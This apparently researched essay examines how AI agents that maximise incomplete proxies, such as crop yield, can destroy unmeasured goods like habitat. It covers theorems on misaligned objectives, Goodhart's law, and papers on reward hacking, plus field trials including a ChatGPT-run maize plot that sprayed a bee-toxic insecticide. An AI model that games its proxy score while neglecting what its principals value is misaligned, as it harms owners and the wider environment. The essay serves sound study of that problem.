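Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A resource constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, rules out having more of everything, because $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ cannot fall below a minimum $b_i$. The person gives the agent a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the agent maximizes it.

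Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. This follows because, if some habitat were left above its floor, the agent could raise the proxy by turning a little of it into yield, so the state would not be final.

A floor may be tolerable, though. If three of the farm's ten units are too steep to plough, the agent has to stop at $y = 7$, where the value is 3.04, the same as at the start. If four are too steep, it has to stop at $y = 6$, where the value is 3.18 and the owner is better off than at the start.

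The second result gives the conditions under which full optimisation must push utility below any level one cares to name:

1. For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
2. The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when people care less and less about further gains in each attribute relative to what those gains use up, given some technical conditions on $U$ and $C$. In the land example, the value of habitat falls without limit as $h$ approaches zero, so the agent can do unlimited damage. If the farm's true value were $2y + h$, the first condition would fail. An extra unit of yield would always be worth two units of habitat, so the agent would be right to plough everything.

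Choosing the measured attributes more carefully doesn't avoid the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. They gave the agent each possible pair as its proxy, and every pair eventually left people worse off than at the start.

A proxy can be catastrophic even if it leaves no attribute out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism, made in a review, that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the real goal. The paper then gives a condition under which some such proxies are catastrophic too. In the land example, the proxy $y + h/2$ gives credit for habitat, but ploughing each unit still raises the agent's score by half a point, so the agent ploughs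 them all.

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses among a finite number of outcomes, none of which people regard as perfect. Misjudging one outcome can then be enough to cause disaster. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The agent values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. These results prove that a harmful proxy can pass a strict test, but they don't prove that a typical proxy will be harmful.

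### Remedies that need somebody to look

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. In one, the agent can keep every attribute the proxy leaves out at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. On a farm where all the land is in use, that would keep $y$ at 3, but the agent could still look for ways to grow more on those three units.

Alternatively, the owner can keep revising the objective to reward whichever good they currently value most per extra unit of resource. In the land example, that value is $1/y$ for yield and $1/h$ for habitat. At the start, 1/3 is larger than 1/7, so the owner should reward yield. At $y = 5$ the two values are equal, and the owner should stop the agent. This method is guaranteed to work only if the agent never destroys habitat without gaining yield in return and changes the land slowly compared with how often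 the owner checks.

In the combined method, the agent trades off only the attributes that matter most and least at that moment and leaves the rest alone. This leads to the best possible state if the owner keeps updating the choice of attributes.

The revising depends on the owner knowing how much habitat is left, so somebody has to measure the good that the agent doesn't. Frequent checks help only if the damage is visible at the time. Plochmann thought the decline he described in German spruce took about a century to show clearly.

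### Goods that help the harvest

The simplest exception to the argument is a good that raises yield. Suppose the agent crops $x$ units of land, and each unit of habitat shelters enough pollinators and pest-eating insects to raise the yield of every cropped unit by 0.2:

$$y = x\,(1 + 0.2\,h), \qquad x + h = 10$$

An agent that maximises $y$ now stops at $x = 7.5$, because ploughing the last 2.5 units would reduce the harvest from 11.25 to 10. It would do this without any concern for wildlife, as long as it had accurate data about its own fields. But an owner who values $\ln y + \ln h$ would want about 6.1 units of habitat. The agent leaves only 2.5 because it values habitat only for its effect on the crop.

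Crop diversity may be a real example. Antoine, Bourgeon and de Sousa (2025), in *Agricultural Productivity and Biodiversity Effects*, a preprint in the archive of France's agricultural research institute, INRAE, analysed 40 crops in 41,820 counties across 148 countries. They measured diversity by the effective number of crops, which is four when four crops have equal areas and little more than one when a county is almost entirely under maize. They estimate that when the effective number of other crops in a county rose by 1%, yields rose by 5.95% for maize, 3.76% for rice and 1.61% for wheat. They attribute this to pests spreading less easily when their preferred plant is scarcer, and to a varied landscape supporting more of the pests' enemies.

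These figures are surprisingly large. The economists cite a review of 52 studies that puts the average benefit of a 1% rise in diversity at 0.75%. In a simulation based on their estimates, the maize harvest more than doubles on average when 1% of the land is taken away from maize in places where it dominates, which is hard to believe. The result also depends on the method. Because high yields can lead farmers to specialise, the economists used soil and climate to predict how diverse each county would be, and based their estimates on the prediction. Ordinary regressions across all the crops, with controls for each county, gave the opposite result. The yield data date from around 2000, and sugarcane seemed to do worse with more diversity. The direction of the effect on maize, rice and wheat is plausible, but the sizes are doubtful.

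Even if diversity raises yields, an agent that runs a single farm has too little reason to provide it. Suppose a county has 100 similar farms, and switching one field from maize to a less profitable crop costs its farmer €50 but reduces pest damage across the county by €1,000. The farmer's share of that benefit is €10, so an agent working for this farmer keeps the maize. Every other agent makes the same calculation, and the county gives up €950 for each field that doesn't change.

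Antoine and colleagues estimated the size of this gap for eight crops in 84 French counties. A planner who maximised only each county's total farm revenue would choose 33% more crop diversity than the farmers did. When the calculation left out the benefits of variety among the other crops, the figure was still 26%, so most of the gain came from concentrating less on any one crop. A company whose software runs every farm in a county could make the same gain by maximising the farms' joint revenue instead of each farm's separately, but this would not help a bird that doesn't affect the crop.

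### Goods that do not compete for land

Some ecological goods use up nothing that the crop needs. For example, two sprays may cost the same and kill the same weeds, but one is worse for bees. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that more of one good always leaves less room for the others. A yield-maximising agent gains nothing by either harming or sparing the bees, so it may pick either spray.

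Holmstrom and Milgrom's salaried worker, who doesn't mind how to divide the day, follows the employer's wishes. Likewise, a simple instruction could get an agent to choose the gentler spray whenever two options score the same. The agent would have to treat nearly equal scores as ties, since otherwise it would choose the harsher spray to save one cent.

### How hard an agent can safely push

The last exception is weak optimisation. An agent that stopped at $y = 5$ would do only good, and many current agents can't push yield far anyway. The simulated maize agents described earlier, for example, choose fertiliser and water but cannot plough a field margin.

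Goodhart's law is the popular claim that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. The claim is too strong as a general law, and theorists have recently tried to establish when it holds.

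Majka and El-Mhamdi write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error, and ask what happens to $G$ as one selects for ever higher scores. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation between the two, each further unit of score adds about 0.8 units of the true goal on average. They call this benign, although the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases still falls to zero. The outcome can be much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. In their example, large errors also tend to accompany low true value, and selecting for higher scores drives the goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the favourable case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation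 remains useful.

When an agent compares ten thousand plans for a farm, the risk of choosing by forecast depends on how bad the worst omissions are. The plan with the best forecast is probably a good one if each forecast leaves out only modest harm. But if a few plans have high forecasts because they drain a marsh, a thorough search will find those plans and rank them near the top.

There is also some theory about where to stop. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of answers grows. It may rise and then fall, as in the land example, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Their method for finding the turning point needs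 a sample of answers scored on both true quality and the proxy. The equivalent for a farm would be a set of plans whose ecological results somebody has measured.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind produces a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that, however tightly that information is limited, some objective pursued with some degree of restraint does better than the starting point. They call this Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't tell an owner how much restraint is right. The catastrophe result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value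 of the others. That seems too pessimistic for land, where a field that resembles last year's usually has a similar value.

A more practical bound starts from what the farmer already does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true value in the situations that existing practice produces. Let $g$ be the new policy's average gain on the proxy, in standard deviations. Let $D$ measure how far the new policy departs from the old one, rising steeply as it favours situations that used to be rare. Then

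$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - g^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of $g = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.2 standard deviations when the departure is small ($D = 2$). At $D = 5$ the bound falls to −0.4, so the same proxy gain could hide a true loss. There is no guarantee if the new policy creates situations that never arose under the old one, so records from a farm that has always kept its hedges can't be used to guarantee what will happen when an agent removes them.

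An agent might also care partly about the unmeasured good, because of its training or its instructions. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. They let $\lambda$ be the degree to which the score, and not the owner's real goal, drives the agent. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they prove that the agent puts too little into what the score omits, as long as its resources are limited. If we put their weights into the land example, with equal weight on both goods and on the score, the agent chooses

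$$y = \frac{10}{2-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the agent crops 6.7 units, and the value is 3.10, still above the starting point. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it crops 9.1 units, and the value drops to 2.11. In this model the agent is certain to neglect the unmeasured good, but whether it does serious harm depends on how heavily it weights the score.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents receive more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair does, 10 tools need at least 55 checks, one for each tool and one for each pair, and 20 tools need at least 210. An owner who checks only the individual tools would cover 18% of these with 10 tools and under 10% with 20. This count weights trivial and serious interactions equally, and many pairs of farm tools probably don't interact at all. A sprayer and an irrigation system do, since watering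 too soon after spraying can wash the chemical off the leaves and into the soil, even when each machine passes its own test.

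## What farm machines and AI farm managers do today, and what field evidence shows

Few farms have one program that controls both the sprayer and the irrigation. Most farmers buy machines that each do a single job, and the makers tune each machine to a narrow measure of performance. These machines already work on millions of acres, and the measures they are tuned to leave out many of the same ecological goods. Software that plans a whole season exists mostly in trials, which come closest to testing the kind of agent described so far.

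### Machines that do one job

| System | What it takes in | What it decides | What its makers tune it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-rate spreader | Soil tests, old yield maps, satellite images or a crop sensor | How much fertiliser each part of a field gets | Yield or profit from the fertiliser |
| Camera-guided sprayer | Images of the ground ahead of the boom | Which nozzles open, and when | Killing the weeds with little herbicide |
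| Driverless planter | Satellite position, cameras and a field map | Steering, speed and when to stop | Straight rows, even seed spacing and no collisions |
| Forest harvester | The diameter and length of each trunk | Where to cut the trunk into logs | The sale value of the logs |

A variable-rate spreader follows a map that divides the field into zones, and whoever draws the map has to decide how much nitrogen to put on a poor patch. If the crop there lacks nitrogen, a larger dose will raise its yield to match the rest of the field. If the soil is too thin or dry, the crop can't use the extra nitrogen and much of it will wash away, so a smaller dose is more profitable. The spreader can therefore increase or reduce pollution, depending on the map.

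The best-known camera-guided sprayer is John Deere's See & Spray. Cameras photograph the ground along a boom up to 120 feet wide, software distinguishes weeds from crop plants, and the nozzle above each weed opens briefly. The farmer can adjust how readily it sprays. A cautious farmer has good reason to choose a setting that sprays more readily, because a missed weed competes with the crop and drops seed, while spraying where there is no weed wastes only a little herbicide.

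Deere reports that farmers used See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicide by nearly half on average. Non-residual herbicides kill weeds that have already come up. Many farmers also cover the whole field with a residual herbicide that stops seeds from sprouting, so their total herbicide use falls by less than half. Deere also says farmers saved about 31 million gallons of "herbicide mix", but most of that mix is water. Five million acres is under 3% of the area that US farmers plant with maize and soybeans. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) describes a newer version, which a Deere product manager presented at an Illinois trade show, that also makes targeted applications of products other than herbicides and scouts the field as it drives.

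Driverless planting is newer, and a 2,000-acre Kentucky farm made the news for it in September 2026. As with automated steering, a person still makes the plan, but no driver is watching the ground. A driver who sees a killdeer, a plover that nests on bare soil, can steer around its eggs. A driverless planter will do that only if its makers trained it to treat a small bird as an obstacle.

Forest harvesters already have both a human driver and a computer that works out how to cut each trunk. The machine grips a tree, fells it, strips the branches and feeds the trunk through rollers that measure it. The computer predicts the shape of the rest of the trunk, compares the possible ways of cutting it and picks the one with the highest total price, using the sawmills' prices for each combination of length and diameter. The driver leaves some trees standing for birds and beetles, often because a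 certification scheme requires it. Researchers in Sweden have tested an unmanned machine that finds and loads cut logs. If unmanned machines also did the felling, somebody would have to write down which trees to leave.

Software also helps schedule felling. Heureka, a planning system from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, can search for the schedule with the highest present value, which discounts future income for interest. It can also project how much dead wood a schedule will leave. Because dead wood adds nothing to the present value, it affects the search only if the planner requires a minimum amount.

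### ChatGPT in a Nebraska maize contest

In 2024 Nipuna Chamara and colleagues at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln entered ChatGPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in the university's farm-management contest, TAPS. That year the organisers added decisions on insecticide and on when to kill the winter cover crop. According to the TAPS *Farm Management Competitions Report*, each of the 38 teams had three randomly placed plots in the same irrigated field, and the organisers scaled each team's results up to a 3,000-acre farm.

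Chamara's team used the model to choose the seed, the date for killing the cover crop, the irrigation, the nitrogen applied through the irrigation system, and the pesticide. They gave it decisions from earlier contests, soil laboratory reports, the organisers' emails, and current weather and soil moisture readings. The model did not decide when to sell the grain. Walters (2026), who co-wrote the study, explains in *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* that the researchers occasionally changed the model's recommendations when they had information it lacked, so the results reflect both its recommendations and their changes.

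The AI's plots ranked eighth of 31 entries in yield, significantly above the average of the farmers' plots. They ranked thirteenth in agronomic efficiency, the extra grain per pound of nitrogen compared with a plot that got no irrigation and only a small starter dose of nitrogen. TAPS lists the teams by number and doesn't identify the AI, but only Farm 20 has both ranks, so its figures are very probably the AI's.

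| | Farm 20 (probably the AI) | Farm 16 (most efficient) | Farm 6 (most profitable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, pounds per acre | 210 | 110 | 192 |
| Irrigation, inches | 11.20 | 7.76 | 8.96 |
| Yield, bushels per acre | 277.8 | 285.3 | 294.1 |
| Extra grain per inch of irrigation, bushels | 6.31 | 10.08 | 9.70 |
| Cost, dollars per acre | 1,108 | 1,033 | 1,081 |
| Price received, dollars per bushel | 4.03 | 4.09 | 4.28 |
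| Profit, dollars per acre | 10 | 134 | 178 |

The fourth row compares each farm with the unirrigated control, which yielded 207.1 bushels. For Farm 20 that gives

$$\frac{277.8 - 207.1}{11.20} \approx 6.31$$

bushels per inch, against an average of 7.75 for the teams that irrigated. Farm 20 also used about 40% more water than the average team.

Walters attributes the AI's modest profit to simple grain sales, which the researchers handled. That explains part of it, since Farm 20 received 11 cents a bushel less than the contest average, which cost it about $31 an acre. But Farm 16 sold its grain for only six cents a bushel more than Farm 20 and made $124 an acre more. Lower costs accounted for $75 of that difference, the largest part. Farm 16 applied 100 pounds less nitrogen and 3.4 inches less water, yet grew more maize. If the AI managed Farm 20, its heavy use of inputs probably hurt its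 profit at least as much as the grain sales did.

Farm 20's decision to spray insecticide is more worrying. It used Brigade, whose active ingredient, bifenthrin, is highly toxic to bees and fish. Of the 33 teams in the published results, 23 sprayed no insecticide. The university's entomologists later found that spraying had brought no economic benefit because there were few of the target caterpillars. They counted surviving caterpillars and damaged ears of maize, so the contest has no record of how the spray affected other insects. A human team could easily have made the same choice, and eight other teams did. But if the product was cheap and the harm didn't appear in the results, neither the model nor a person trying to win had much reason to avoid spraying.

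The study covered one season in one field with three plots per team, and a different year could easily have changed the ranking. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024, and several generations of stronger models had followed by the time the study appeared in 2026. Walters reports that the model performed poorly when it lacked weather forecasts, irrigation costs or data on how the field varied from place to place. Better models and better data would probably have fixed much of that, but the model would still have had no information about the bees, because nobody was counting them.

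Chamara tried again in 2025 with a system that could look up current weather and market news. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), a trade-press report, says the AI suggested fixing a price for the maize early because new tariffs had unsettled the market. The report also credits his team with the highest yield in a maize contest at Mead, Nebraska, and the university's IANR News calls it a winning entry. However, the official prize list, in Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026), gives the Mead yield awards to other people and doesn't mention Chamara. The organisers let some research teams take part without competing for prizes, which might explain the difference. Until someone clears this up, the 2024 result is safer to rely on.

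### A wheat planner with a ceiling on nitrogen

A language model had much less freedom in an English trial on winter wheat. The system that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, tested works in four steps:

1. At sowing, a statistical model predicts the yield at three nitrogen doses: 0, 144 and 288 kg per hectare. It draws on 53 seasons of a long-running experiment at Rothamsted, an English research station. A curve through the three points gives a predicted yield $Y(N)$ for any dose $N$.
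2. The program finds the most profitable dose and adjusts it towards what has worked in the long run.
3. In spring, the grower describes what has changed, such as a field too wet for the tractor. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, proposes a new timetable of doses. It may lower the season's total but not raise it.
4. An agronomist accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.

Profit here means the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen, with both expressed as tonnes of grain per hectare:

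$$Y(N) - \frac{\rho}{1000}\,N$$

where $\rho$ is the number of kilograms of grain that would pay for one kilogram of nitrogen. As in the simulated maize formula described earlier, nitrogen has a price but the nitrate in a stream does not.

The choice of objective can greatly change how much nitrogen a planner applies. Suppose a field's yield follows $Y(N) = 10 - 6(0.9945)^N - 0.005N$, a curve of the type that Wang and colleagues use, and $\rho$ is 5. A planner that maximised yield would apply 343 kg of nitrogen per hectare and harvest 7.38 tonnes, while one that maximised profit would apply 217 kg and harvest 7.10 tonnes. Profit changes very little near its peak, so cutting the dose by another 30 kg would cost the farmer the equivalent of 26 kg of grain, less than 0.4% of the harvest. A planner that maximised only profit would not propose this cut, even though a town that has to remove nitrate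 from its drinking water might pay for it.

In field trials from 2024 to 2026, the system applied 21% less nitrogen than standard practice on average, with no significant loss of yield in any of the seven comparisons. The trials were small, though, and the margins of error wide, so a modest loss could have gone undetected. The saving also depends on the practice the system replaced. At one site in 2025, standard practice was 320 kg of nitrogen per hectare, although yield levelled off at about 150 kg of nitrogen. The system recommended 197 kg. A farmer who already followed the official British fertiliser guide well would have saved less, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide remains competitive at typical prices. In 2024, an earlier version of their model recommended 18% more nitrogen than standard practice, with no gain in yield.

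Grain protein was the first thing to decline under the AI's plan. British bread mills usually want wheat with 13% protein, and protein rises with nitrogen. In the 2025 harvest, before the language model was part of the system, protein was lower than under standard practice at all five sites, significantly so at four. The planner had maximised the value of the grain by weight without accounting for quality. The next season, the adjusted plans reserved a late dose of nitrogen for protein, and the difference from standard practice was no longer significant at either of the two sites tested. The nitrogen saving was also smaller that year, which may have helped.

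This omission was easy to correct because laboratories measure protein cheaply at every harvest and mills pay for it. The trial provides much less evidence about pollution. Wang and colleagues measured nitrous oxide at three sites in one season and found no significant difference. At one site, the average was higher under the AI's plan, at 61.5 milligrams of nitrogen per square metre against 38.7, but readings varied so much between plots that this could be chance. Putting less nitrogen on a field usually means less nitrate in the water, but they did not measure nitrate leaving the fields, so nobody knows how much less in this case.

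The language model handled 18 cases in its first season, on two commercial farms and two trial sites. In 17 of them, the grower raised a practical problem. Six of these concerned weather, four machinery, four cost and three protein, and none concerned a stream or wildlife. In the remaining case, the model mistakenly applied the rules for animal-feed wheat to a crop grown for bread, and the agronomist caught the mistake the same day. This is a good reason to keep the agronomist, though one mistake in 18 cases is too few to estimate an error rate.

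### What reviews of the evidence find

The main recent review of field evidence is *Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability*, published in *npj Sustainable Agriculture* in January 2026. Precision agriculture usually means technology that varies treatment within a field. The review covered 444 academic publications on precision agriculture and sustainability, of which only 54 presented evidence from field trials or models. Of those 54, 45 found an environmental benefit. The best evidence was for variable-rate technology in grain farming, which reduced fertiliser use compared with treating the whole field the same.

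Advocates can cite the 83% of studies with evidence that found a benefit, while critics can cite the 88% of publications that had no such evidence. The reviewers also complain that some academics make claims without adequate support. The 83% may overstate the benefits, because it counts studies that found any benefit, however small, and researchers are more likely to publish a trial that worked. Many of the benefits are savings of fertiliser, pesticide, water or fuel, which are good in themselves but are only proxies for cleaner rivers or more insects.

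Meta-analyses, which average the measured results of separate trials, tend to look more favourable than this review. Much of the difference comes from what they measure. A meta-analysis estimates how much a technology saved where researchers measured it, so it would exclude the 390 publications without evidence. The *npj* review assesses how well the literature supports claims about the technology. Variable-rate fertiliser could therefore work well in trials even if most claims about precision agriculture lack support.

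Trials can also overstate how much of an input a technology will save once farmers adopt it. A trial fixes the crop and the area, but farmers can change both in response to the saving. Economists who studied farms in western Kansas found that farmers who switched to more efficient sprinklers pumped more groundwater afterwards, partly because they began growing thirstier crops. A profit-maximising agent would do the same, because if each millimetre of irrigation produces more grain, the agent has a reason to irrigate fields that weren't worth irrigating before.

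The reviews therefore indicate that varying the dose within a grain field can save fertiliser, especially where farmers had been applying too much. We know far less about whether this helps rivers or bird populations.

### How precision can help wildlife or harm it

The clearest benefit to wildlife comes from spraying less. Wind carries some of every spray beyond the crop, into hedges, ditches and flower margins. If a sprayer treats only half of a field, less spray drifts, and insects in the unsprayed parts escape direct contact. This would matter more for insecticides than for herbicides, so wildlife could benefit if newer sprayers become able to target insect pests accurately.

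But herbicides also affect wildlife by killing weeds, and a more accurate sprayer does not prevent this. Many insects feed on weeds, and farmland birds eat weed seeds. In large British field trials published in 2003, researchers compared conventional crops with varieties that tolerate a powerful herbicide. The tolerant beet and spring rape had fewer weeds and butterflies than the conventional crops. The reverse was true in maize, where the conventional herbicides killed more weeds. The effect on insects depended largely on how many weeds survived, so a sprayer that hits every weed with half the herbicide could still leave very little food for insects and birds.

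Precision farming can also remove the uneven places that wildlife uses. Most fields have patches where the crop grows thinly because the ground is wet, stony or poor. Wildflowers come up in the gaps, some wild bees nest in the bare soil, and skylarks can land and look for food. In a horizon scan of developments that may soon affect European pollinators, experts warned that precision farming could even out these patches. A yield map marks them as places where the farm is losing grain. The farmer can then fix them one by one with a variable-rate spreader or a new drain, and could drive out the skylarks without ever deciding to.

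The same map could help protect the patches. If a corner of the field loses money every year, the most profitable choice may be to stop planting it and let grass and flowers grow. British farmers already leave small unsown plots in winter wheat for skylarks, and a satellite-guided seed drill can lift at the same points each year to leave them. An agent that counts only yield and ignores costs will keep trying to repair a poor patch, while one that counts profit will sometimes give it up but will still repair any patch where the extra grain pays for the work.

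For this reason, total fertiliser or herbicide use is not enough to judge a precision system. If a farm halved its herbicide use but also drained its last two wet corners, its chemical figures would look excellent even though the lapwings that nested in those corners would be gone.

### Who benefits and who controls the software

The HEAL (health, environment, agriculture and labour) Food Alliance, a US coalition, doubts the environmental claims made for precision agriculture. In Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced 'Precision Agriculture' and AI*, HEAL organiser Celize Christy says that people present it as a "silver bullet for sustainability", but that "it really is not that much different." HEAL also warns that unequal access to the technology could deepen racial and economic inequality in farming, according to Food Tank (2026), a non-profit that covers food policy.

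IPES-Food, an international panel of experts on food systems, is more concerned that alliances between large farm suppliers and technology companies are gaining control over data, seed, chemicals and farming decisions. Food Tank quotes its complaint that these companies are shaping "what the future of farming looks like". The panel also connects this to farms merging into larger ones.

The companies reply that their products save farmers money and chemicals and leave farmers in charge. Deere's herbicide figures are the main example of the claimed savings. High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that turns years of field and machine data into advice "while keeping farmers in control".

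Christy's view that precision farming is little different from ordinary farming seems too strong for fertiliser and herbicide, where savings of a fifth or a half are worthwhile even if the companies choose flattering comparisons. Her view is better supported for sustainability as a whole, because so few studies have traced the effects of those savings on water or wildlife. HEAL's point about access also fits the official US figures given earlier, in which automated steering was more common on large crop farms than on midsize ones. Those figures don't show whether the technology makes farms merge or whether large farms can more easily afford it.

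IPES-Food's argument about control matters even if every product works as its makers promise. A farmer who can refuse each piece of advice keeps some control, but the company decides which data the assistant uses and which results it is designed to improve, and thousands of farmers may receive advice based on those choices. If the choices leave out wild bees, a farmer who knows the land can correct the advice on one farm. The company could correct it for everyone but has little commercial reason to, because its customers pay for better harvests and lower costs.

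## Measuring more of the land, and what an indicator misses

If a company leaves wild bees out of an agent's data because counting them costs too much, a cheaper method could allow the company to include them. Instruments have improved quickly for some ecological goods, such as songbirds and river water, and much less for others, such as soil carbon. They usually produce an indicator, a proxy for the state of a good, as a butterfly count is for the health of a grassland. Better indicators reduce the problem, but a reading protects a good only if it can change what the agent does.

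### What the instruments detect, and how accurately

Satellite images are the cheapest place to start. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same field every few days, and anyone can download the pictures for free. If the sky is clear, they show within days when somebody has felled a wood or ploughed up a meadow. They are much less useful for anything below the surface or narrower than a 10-metre pixel, so most hedges and flower margins blur into the field. Ardö, Holm and Ljung (2026), in *Soil organic carbon assessment in perennial agriculture*, tested whether greenness seen from space could guide soil sampling on a 20-hectare site in southern Sweden. They found no difference in soil carbon between the greenest and the least green parts. The site was fairly uniform, though, and greenness might be a better guide across a more varied landscape.

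To measure soil carbon directly, somebody has to take cores and send them to a laboratory. Carbon varies so much from one spot to the next that a real change is hard to detect. Ardö and colleagues calculated the smallest change that a survey could reliably find:

$$\text{smallest detectable change} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,(t_\alpha + t_\beta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between samples and $n$ is the number of samples. The two $t$ values allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real change. On the Swedish site, $\sigma$ was 2.94 milligrams of carbon per gram of soil. With ten samples, the $t$ values add up to about 3.65, so the smallest detectable change is 3.4 milligrams per gram, nearly a fifth of the carbon in the topsoil. A Swedish carbon-credit scheme assumes that better management adds 0.3 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. At that rate, the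 improvement would take 51 years to detect with ten samples, and detecting it within five years would take about 800 samples.

*Soil Sampling Methodology and Economics* (Morton, Torbert and Prior, 2025) calculates the cost of such samples in the United States. A crew of three needs a day to drill 100 cores from 300 acres. Workers then cut each core into three sections, dry and weigh them, and post them to a laboratory. The total is $197 per core, or $66 per acre, and about half of that is for start-up equipment. Without the equipment, each core costs about $95, so 800 cores would cost about $76,000. On the Swedish site, those 800 cores would confirm an extra 30 tonnes of carbon (110 tonnes of carbon dioxide). Even at half the price, the measurement would cost over $300 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far more than soil carbon credits usually earn.

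Laboratories also add errors. Even, Machmuller and colleagues (2025), in *Large errors in soil carbon measurements attributed to inconsistent sample processing*, sent portions of the same soils to eight commercial laboratories without telling them about the comparison. For one soil, one laboratory reported 0.40% organic carbon and another reported 1.46%. Across all the soils, 28% of the organic carbon results fell outside the range that a North American certification programme accepts, although most of the laboratories held its certificate. However, the programme sends them soil that is already sieved and ground, and differences in sieving and grinding seem to have caused much of the error.

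Carbon in forest soils is no easier to measure. *Designing National Forest Inventories for Accurate Estimation of Soil Carbon Change* puts the smallest change that a national survey could detect over ten years at 4 to 4.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare, depending on the soil layer. A forest could therefore lose a third of a tonne per hectare every year for a decade without the survey detecting it.

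Nitrate in water is much easier to follow because it absorbs ultraviolet light, which lets a sensor calculate its concentration on the spot. According to *SentemQC*, a study of sensor quality control in streams, such a sensor takes a reading every minute and is accurate to within 3% or half a milligram of nitrogen per litre. That is precise enough for most purposes, since the US limit for drinking water is 10 milligrams per litre. But each sensor costs up to $35,000 to build and install and about $8,750 a year to maintain, according to *Support Iowa Water Quality Monitoring* (2026), a fact sheet that argues for public funding. The University of Iowa runs 70 of them in the state's rivers and posts new readings online every 15 minutes. Valley News Today reported in July 2026 that the network had received no direct state funding that legislative session but was still running. The university's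 water institute, IIHR (2026), is now combining the readings with satellite data to build an early-warning system for cities that get their drinking water from the rivers.

A river sensor measures the nitrate from every farm upstream together, so its readings are little help in judging one farm's agent. A sensor in the farm's own drain would solve that problem. However, *Truncating leguminous fixation and post‐harvest scavenging*, a study of potato rotations, points out that the concentration in a drain doesn't by itself show how much nitrate the field has lost. A field that drains 200 mm of water at 10 milligrams per litre loses 20 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while one that drains 100 mm at the higher concentration of 15 milligrams per litre loses only 15 kg. Nitrate may also take years to reach a deep well, so readings there may reflect how a previous owner farmed.

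Sound recorders have made birds far cheaper to survey. A basic recorder costs around a hundred dollars, and BirdNET, a free program, identifies species from their calls. Its accuracy depends heavily on its settings. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2025) compared the program with experts on 15.5 hours of recordings from a roof in Munich. The experts heard 23 species, but BirdNET listed 93 with its standard settings. With the best settings, it listed 20, including 18 that the experts had heard, and a second listening confirmed one of the other two. It missed five species that the experts had heard. The researchers chose those settings using the same recordings they tested them on, so a farm that copied the settings should expect somewhat worse results.

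*National-scale acoustic monitoring of avian biodiversity and migration* (Bick, Bakkestuen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in forests across Norway. From April to June 2022, 28 solar-powered recorders sent sound to a server over the mobile network, so results came in almost at once. An ornithologist checked the program's identifications of 67 species, and for 57 of them at least 80% were correct. The recorders worked 77% of the time and covered many days when nobody was surveying, but people did better on days when both were working. For three common migrants, only the human survey found the bird on 42 occasions, and only the recorders did on 13. *Seasonality and Grazing Exclusions Shape Bird Community Dynamics in West African Drylands* notes that recorders also under-count quiet species. In addition, one bird that sings all morning can sound much like several birds.

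Traces of DNA can reveal animals that make no sound. A surveyor filters pond water or collects soil, and a laboratory matches the DNA against a library of known species. Laboratories typically charge $100 to a few hundred dollars per sample and take days or weeks to return results. The method is good at finding newts and fish that a person with a net might miss, but poor at showing how many there are. It can also detect species that don't live on the farm, because streams carry DNA from other people's land. DNA in soil can outlast the organism that left it, so mud from a pond drained last month could still give a positive result.

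### How an agent decides what to measure

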